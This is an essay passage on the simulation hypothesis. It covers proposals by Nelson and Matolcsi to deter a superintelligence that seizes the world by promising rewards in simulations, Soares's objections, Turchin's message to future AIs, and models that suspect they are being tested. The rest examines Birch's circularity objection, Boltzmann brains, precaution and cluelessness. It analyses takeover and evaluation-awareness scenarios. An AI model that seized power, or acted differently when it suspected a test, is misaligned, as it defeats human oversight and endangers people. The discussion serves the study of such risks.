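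If a superintelligence seizes everything, it gets a reward of 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation. If it leaves people reasonably free, it gets 0.999 in both. Let *p* be its credence that it is simulated. Seizing everything has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, compared with 0.999 for leaving people free, so the AI should leave them free whenever *p* is above 0.1%. The threshold is this low because leaving people free lowers its real-world reward by only 0.001.

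Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but worth trying, and he listed several ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the simulation hypothesis, or its makers might have programmed it to assume its world was real. It might aim never to give in to threats or rewards. Its goals might also refer only to things outside any simulation, so nothing inside one could tempt it.

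Matolcsi would solve the last problem by rewarding AIs with real planets. He proposes that if humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its goals, it should later simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe if it prevents other dangerous AIs and permanently commits itself to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this commitment before it becomes intelligent enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people or tests the simulation hypothesis first, it gets at most a computer to run on.

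An AI that takes over our world wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it gives up one planet if its world is real, or gains ten if it is in such a simulation. If it assigns probability *c* to being in one, the expected value of sparing humanity is 10*c* − (1 − *c*) planets, which is positive when *c* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Once it has committed to sparing humanity, it can test the simulation hypothesis or colonize space without losing the reward.

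Matolcsi would offer a different deal to an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. The AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. Its chance of survival would be 50% if it only left people alone, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Such an AI would have little use for the rest of the universe, so it would lose little by handing over power.

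If sparing people delayed the AI's expansion, the AI could lose much more than one planet. A year's delay would lose it about three galaxies, or 300 billion planets if each galaxy contains a hundred billion. Matolcsi replies that humanity could offer more in return. He estimates that, allowing for competition from expanding alien civilizations, a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. If humanity gave it one part in ten million, that would be at least ten times the loss.

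### Whether anyone could afford to keep the promise

Matolcsi was replying to the AI researcher Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not make a hostile AI spare us. Both think humanity couldn't trick an AI into giving up half the universe, because the simulators would have to offer it even more in return. They disagree about whether a small bargain could work.

Soares argued that humanity's chance of building an aligned AI might be far smaller than it looks. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may not know which outcome is already almost inevitable. In his example, success would require 75 more coincidences, each with even odds, so humanity would succeed in only one in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) possible futures.

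This objection is powerful against a bargain with an AI that wants as many resources as possible. Let *s* be the chance that a civilization like ours succeeds, *B* the total it would pay across all its simulations, and *x* the cost to a hostile AI of sparing people. The AI should accept only if

*s* × *B* > (1 − *s*) × *x*

Running more simulations makes the AI surer that it is simulated but divides the same payment among more copies, so it doesn't help unless the total payment grows too. If *B* is ten times *x*, then *s* must be above 1/11. If *s* is one in 4 × 10²², then *B* must be about 4 × 10²² times *x*. Ord's figures imply roughly 15 billion reachable galaxies, or about 10²¹ planets by the same rough count, which is too few for humanity to get back even the Earth in exchange. An AI that valued only survival would accept a much smaller payment, because a place on a computer takes far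 fewer resources than a planet.

Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider the chances of any civilization similar to ours, perhaps starting from where we were 200 years ago, and that these are probably not tiny. He adds that simulators could make an AI underestimate humanity's chances, so it couldn't trust a very low estimate. But an AI that distrusts its own reasoning that much should also distrust the reasoning that led it to expect ten planets.

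Soares also thought a successful civilization might have better uses for its resources. Matolcsi expects at least a few people would pay for the program, and has said he would. This is plausible for a small bargain, since a single wealthy person might be able to fund all of it. Soares's other worry was that the survivors would have to guess the goals of a hostile AI in another possible world. That wouldn't be a problem in Matolcsi's version, because the simulators would create the AI themselves and could examine its goals.

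Matolcsi and Nelson both note that a hostile AI could also make a promise of its own, planning to take over the universe and then simulate its early life many times, letting every copy succeed. Suppose humanity's successors would run a million simulations that reward kindness, and the AI plans a billion that reward conquest. If both sets exist, only about 0.1% of the copies are in simulations that reward kindness. Whether such a plan should reassure the AI depends on whether it treats its own choices as evidence about its situation. The plan would also use resources, which would deter an AI that wanted all of them for something else.

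In 2026, some people who think the world may well be simulated still rejected bargaining with the simulators. A bargain requires simulators who are watching this particular AI and would reward it for sparing people. There could be many other reasons to simulate the arrival of AI, and the suffering in our world makes kind simulators less likely. Matolcsi concedes that an AI might find too many possible simulators to know whom to please, though he thinks this unlikely. He also warns that his proposal would not protect people who died while the AI was taking over, since it might gain more from a quick victory than it would lose in planets.

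Both sides of the bargain depend on what a future AI believes, so some authors have written for AIs directly. Matolcsi hopes that an AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that civilizations like ours make such promises. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence toward humans, and that this simulation may be inside another. An AI would probably discount such evidence because its writers had an obvious interest in being believed.

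### Suspecting a test

Current AI models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, which is different from believing that physics is simulated. Developers do test models in artificial situations, so a model can suspect a test on ordinary evidence and be right. But the test runs on a computer in our world. A model could be certain it was being tested and still have no reason to think that its developers or the laws of physics outside the test were simulated.

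The two suspicions could overlap if developers put an advanced AI in a detailed virtual world to see how it behaved. If that AI ran a physics experiment and found a flaw, it would learn something about its developers' program. The developers might then shut the program down, but that wouldn't affect the physics of the world outside.

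## Whether anyone can reason about unknown simulators

Every estimate of the danger of a shutdown relies on a claim about what lies outside the simulation, such as how much computing power the simulators have or what they want to learn. But people in a simulation would have observed only what is inside it. Bostrom's estimate of a planet-mass computer's power, for example, relies on physics measured here, and if the world is a simulation, its makers could have invented that physics.

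### Evidence that a simulation could have invented

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of being skeptical only where it suits his argument. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computers to estimate how many simulations a future civilization could run. But he also has to assume that we lack good evidence about our own bodies in order to apply the indifference principle, because someone who could tell that their hands were physical and unsimulated would have no reason to base their credence that they are simulated on the number of simulated people. Birch thinks we know at least as much about our own hands as about the ultimate limits of computers.

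Chalmers argues that in a simulation, trees and hands would exist and would be made of bits. Greene uses this point against Birch, because if simulated hands are still hands, knowing that you have hands is no evidence against being simulated. This reply does not address what we can know about the computers running the simulation. If electrons are patterns of bits, physicists have learned the rules that those patterns follow here, but nothing about the machine that computes them.

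The reply also works best for large simulations. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* discusses small ones, which might contain a single city or last only a short time. A person in one would have hands but would be wrong about other continents or last year. The essay objects that it begs the question to insist, without further grounds, that our simulation must be large. Summers and Arvan raise a different doubt, based on panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. They argue that if panpsychism is true, people may be able to live in a simulation only as brains in vats, and would then be wrong about a great deal.

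Bostrom answers the charge of circularity more directly. If we are not simulated, our physics is the real physics and his argument holds, and if we are simulated, then simulations are possible. Birch replies that even if we are simulated, most people like us might not be. For example, the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person.

Birch's objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose our physics is the real physics and there are a thousand simulated people for every unsimulated one. If simulators always showed people the real physics, the odds for anyone who saw it would be 1,000 to 1 in favor of being simulated. If they showed it to only one simulated person in a hundred, the odds would fall to 10 to 1. How confident we should be that we are simulated therefore depends on how often simulators show people something close to the real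 physics. In ancestor simulations they probably would, because simulators replaying their own twentieth century would need physicists who made the same discoveries. Birch sees no reason to expect this of simulators in general.

The simulators' computing power is much harder to infer. A virtual computer can't outperform its host, but Birch points out that the simulators' machine could still be less powerful than all of ours together, because they might be simulating a single observer who only seems to see powerful computers. He thinks the only thing people inside could be confident of about computing outside is that somebody was able to run at least one simulation.

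Turchin and colleagues don't think circularity refutes the simulation argument, but they accept that it casts doubt on guesses about the simulators' computers and ethics. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* applies the point to safety. If engineers found a way to run simulations with far fewer resources, they would have learned about our world's resources, but the basement level might still not have enough to run them.

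### Whether the belief defeats itself

Cosmologists have a similar problem with Boltzmann brains, which are conscious brains that form when particles happen to come together in the right way. In a large enough universe, countless Boltzmann brains would have exactly your present experiences, including your memories. The physicist Sean Carroll called theories in which they outnumber ordinary observers "cognitively unstable." Such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed," in a line quoted in the physicist Don Page's *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017). Anyone who accepts one should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain's memories of astronomy are random, so that person would have no reason to accept the theory.

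The simulation hypothesis looks unstable in the same way. People believe it because of what they know about computers, but if it is true, those facts may be made up.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow what you think is an aspirin and then look at the bottle. The label describes a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you shouldn't trust your reading of it. But suppose you were certain beforehand that the label was accurate and that no other drug or illness could affect your sight. You would then see those words only if you had taken Labelscramble, so seeing them proves that you have. The proof requires only that you knew when such an experience would occur, not that you can read labels.

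The same experience supports different conclusions depending on your background knowledge. If dozens of drugs, eye problems and labeling mistakes could equally well have caused it, something is wrong, but no single explanation is likely. If Labelscramble made people see strings of 100 random characters, a readable label would be almost decisive evidence that you had not taken it.

Elga applies this last case to Boltzmann brains, using an argument he credits to Page and others. Random brains could have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, so you are much more likely to have an orderly human experience if you are an ordinary human than if you are a random brain. Page concludes that standard probability theory is enough to reject theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate.

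The same argument is weaker against simulations, because somebody may have made the experiences orderly on purpose. Schwarz doubts that we can assume this. He thinks most programs that simulated a world would produce much poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours. Someone might object that the people running the simulations would want rich and coherent experiences, but he asks why anyone must be running them, since the computers might have formed by chance. If we started with even odds of being simulated, having orderly experiences would leave those odds unchanged if all simulated people had them, but would change them to 1,000 to 1 against if only one in a thousand did.

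So people can believe that they are simulated without defeating their own reasons. But those reasons include an assumption about what simulators want.

### Simulators who may not resemble us

Greene infers what simulators would do from what researchers and programmers do now, and he calls his conclusions provisional. Bostrom sees no clear way to estimate how closely simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about why they build simulations. He focused his original argument on ancestor simulations because the method is sounder for those.

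Anyone who assumes that we are typical, and that simulators therefore think much as we do, is also claiming that typical observers are like us, which nobody has checked. Carroll's blog post *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) credits the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki with showing this problem with an assumption that may seem modest.

Turchin and colleagues think we are more likely to be simulated by aliens than by our own descendants. People make computer games full of dragons although there are no dragons in human history, so simulators could create humans without having had any in their own history. Aliens might simulate many possible civilizations to find out why they see no others. They might also have visited Earth long after humans died out, found our DNA and re-created us. Or perhaps Earth never existed outside a computer, and something quite unlike us is trying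 out different starting conditions for biological evolution.

These simulators would not all mind being discovered. A discovery could spoil the data of descendants studying their own history, but aliens counting how many civilizations survive long enough to build radio telescopes would lose little if one of them found a grid in its cosmic rays. An AI that humans had built might share none of their research habits, even if it knew all about them.

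Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that our simulators are like Greene's historians, and that a discovery would make such historians ten percentage points more likely to end the simulation. This adds two points to the overall chance of termination. If the effect on other simulators could be anything from a ten-point fall to a ten-point rise, the overall effect is between a six-point fall and a ten-point rise. So even if the claim about historians is right, it isn't enough to show that a discovery is dangerous.

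Some conclusions depend less on simulators resembling us. Whether they were historians, aliens or AIs, they would eventually run short of computing power, unless the basement level allows unlimited computation. The overload argument therefore requires fewer assumptions about motives than the discovery argument, but more about physics.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why anyone would bother to simulate whole worlds in large numbers. He wonders why simulations run for research would be "total" when they could be very local in space and time. One possible reply is that nobody knows what simulators might do. That leaves the simulation hypothesis open, but anyone who gives this reply has little basis for predicting what would make the simulators stop.

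### Precaution and Pascal's Wager

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that a strong precautionary principle can't justify avoiding experiments that might reveal a simulation. Such a principle forbids any act that might lead to catastrophe, however small the chance. If nobody knows how simulators would react to a discovery, the principle forbids both probing, which might spoil their data, and not probing, which might disappoint simulators who want a discovery.

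Greene's rule avoids this contradiction by taking probabilities into account, but people who apply it still need some idea of which danger is greater.

Bostrom thinks it would probably be wise not to run a test that could give clear evidence. He compares trying to hack the simulation to trying to cause a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could. The comparison fits less well for merely measuring cosmic rays, because the harm from a nuclear explosion is well known, but nobody knows how simulators would respond to being discovered.

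Critics of Pascal's Wager raised a similar problem long ago. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. One objection is that there may be other gods, including some who reward people for not believing. If those rewards are also infinite, comparing expected values can't settle which god to bet on, because a one-in-two chance of an infinite reward and a one-in-a-million chance of one both have infinite expected value.

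Greene says people most often respond to his argument by comparing it to Pascal's wager. He replies that his stakes are finite, so a more probable danger outweighs a less probable one of the same size. His hypothesis is also specific. It concerns an ancestor simulation that its programmers have set to stop after certain events, and he thinks current practice gives it some support. He adds that Pascal's argument would be a matter of ordinary philosophical debate if it used finite values and a hypothesis with some evidence behind it.

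Greene is right that finite stakes make the two dangers comparable, but very large stakes almost bring the problem back. If termination would prevent the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's estimate, a difference of one in ten billion between the probabilities of the two dangers amounts to ten million expected lives. Nobody can estimate the motives of simulators that precisely. For someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today, the same difference amounts to less than one expected life. The more people value the distant future, the more their decision depends on such tiny differences.

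### Ignorance that cancels and ignorance that does not

People also make everyday decisions without knowing most of the consequences. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive. What those children do, and the effects of their actions over thousands of years, will almost certainly matter more than the help did.

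We shouldn't expect these effects to actually cancel out. If each were a step forward or backward decided by a coin toss, a million steps would leave you about 800 steps from where you started, on average. But Greaves argues that they cancel in expectation, because you have no more reason to expect any distant effect you can think of from helping than from walking on. You should therefore treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so these effects make no difference to which act is better.

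Many possibilities about simulators cancel out in the same way. A simulator might end a world because its physicists painted a detector blue, or because they painted it green. Physicists have no reason to think either is more likely, so they can ignore both.

Greaves thinks this reasoning fails in what she calls complex cases, and simulation probes seem to be such a case. The reasons on each side are of different kinds. Greene points to spoiled data, while Braddon-Mitchell and Latham point to the simulators' curiosity. Being unable to weigh these reasons doesn't make them equal. If they were exactly equal, any small addition would tip the balance. Hearing about one more historian who had thrown away a spoiled data set would then be enough to decide against a probe, which hardly anyone would find convincing.

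People also cannot solve the problem by treating all motives as equally likely, because the answer would depend on how they listed the motives. Greaves illustrates this with someone taking a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red," the chance of red is one half, but if they are ten colors, it is one tenth. Similarly, dividing simulators into those who would end a world over a discovery and those who would not gives each group a probability of one half, but dividing them into historians, entertainers, alien surveyors and AIs studying their rivals gives the historians a quarter. People may at least agree on a sensible list for books, but nobody has observed a simulator, so it is hard to see what would make one list of motives better than another.

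*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, even the color of the detector might be hard to dismiss. But the distant effects of helping someone across the road would also be hard to dismiss, and the problem would affect every decision, including those that have nothing to do with simulators.

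If Greaves's distinction holds, a single figure for the risk of a probe is too precise, and a range is better. When that range runs from harm to benefit, thinking about simulators doesn't help physicists decide whether to run the probe. They still have their ordinary reasons for and against measuring cosmic rays.

### What survival so far shows

To see what 25 years of open discussion without a shutdown can show, suppose simulators are equally likely to be tolerant or intolerant. Tolerant simulators don't mind the discussion, while intolerant ones have a fixed chance each year of ending a world because of it.

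| Yearly chance that intolerant simulators end the world | Chance that their world lasts 25 years | Credence that ours are intolerant, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 78% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 49.4% |

The record is strong evidence against simulators who are quick to act, but it says almost nothing about patient ones.

Survival is evidence that a world's simulators are tolerant, even though only surviving worlds contain anyone to ask the question, because fewer worlds with intolerant simulators survive. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds of each kind, and those with intolerant simulators have the first row's 10% yearly chance of ending. After 25 years, all 1,000 tolerant worlds remain, along with about 72 of the others. If you are equally likely to be in any of these 1,072 worlds, the chance that yours has intolerant simulators is 72/1,072, or 6.7%, the same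 as in the table.

Someone might instead take their present existence as given and leave the credence at 50%. Elga notes that it is unclear how people should update beliefs about their own place in the world, so this method is not obviously mistaken, but it has strange results. Suppose a woman knows that one of two bottles contains a deadly poison, drinks from one of them, and feels fine the next day. By this method she has learned nothing about which bottle she chose, because she could not have noticed being dead.

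The result also depends on how many worlds each kind of simulator starts. Researchers who throw away spoiled runs might start far more worlds. If they started 10,000 intolerant worlds, about 718 would remain, and the chance of living in one would be 42%.

None of this is evidence against the simulators Greene worries about, because they would act only after an experiment succeeded.

Years of collider runs are evidence about a different danger, that unusual collisions might crash the program. Suppose a fragile program had a 5% chance of crashing in each year that a collider ran. It would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten such years. If we began with 50% credence that our world runs on that kind of program, ten years without a crash would lower it to about 37%. The record is only weak evidence about conditions that nobody has created yet, and it can't rule out simulators who rewind the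 world after each crash.

### What greater intelligence could settle

A superintelligence could probably resolve some of these questions by reasoning alone. It might work out how people should reason about their own survival, or find a mistake in the arguments about circularity that everyone has missed. For any set of physical laws, it might calculate the least computation needed to produce everything people have observed. This would greatly improve the estimates of overload, but it would not show which laws hold outside the simulation.

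A superintelligence might also make better guesses about simulators' motives. Perhaps all advanced civilizations come to want similar things because they face similar problems, such as limited energy and dangerous rivals. If it could show this, Greene's argument would no longer need simulators to resemble us in particular. But its models of other civilizations would rely on evolution and physics as they work here, so they would be of little use for predicting simulators whose world has no scarcity or no evolution.

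New evidence from inside our world could help us judge whether we are simulated at all. Bostrom notes that if humanity came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, it would be less likely that almost all civilizations die out before reaching it. His other two alternatives, including the one on which we are probably simulated, would then become more likely. We would still not know the purpose of any simulators.

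No amount of intelligence can extract information that the evidence does not contain. Suppose an AI thinks our simulators are three times as likely to be historians as alien surveyors, and that both would have produced exactly the same observations so far. By Bayes's rule, the odds are still 3 to 1 however many observations it has made, and it can only reconsider its reasons for starting with those odds.

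Aaronson asks people who raise the simulation hypothesis whether he could learn more about it by examining facts about the world. If not, he says, he might put it far down his list of worries.

Evidence about who the simulators are and what they plan would have to come from the simulators themselves. Bostrom suggests they could make a window pop up in front of you with a message that you are living in a computer simulation, or bring people up to their own level of reality. Such a window would be good evidence that someone was running the world and was willing to admit it. But if the simulators also promised that the simulation would continue, nobody inside it could verify the promise.
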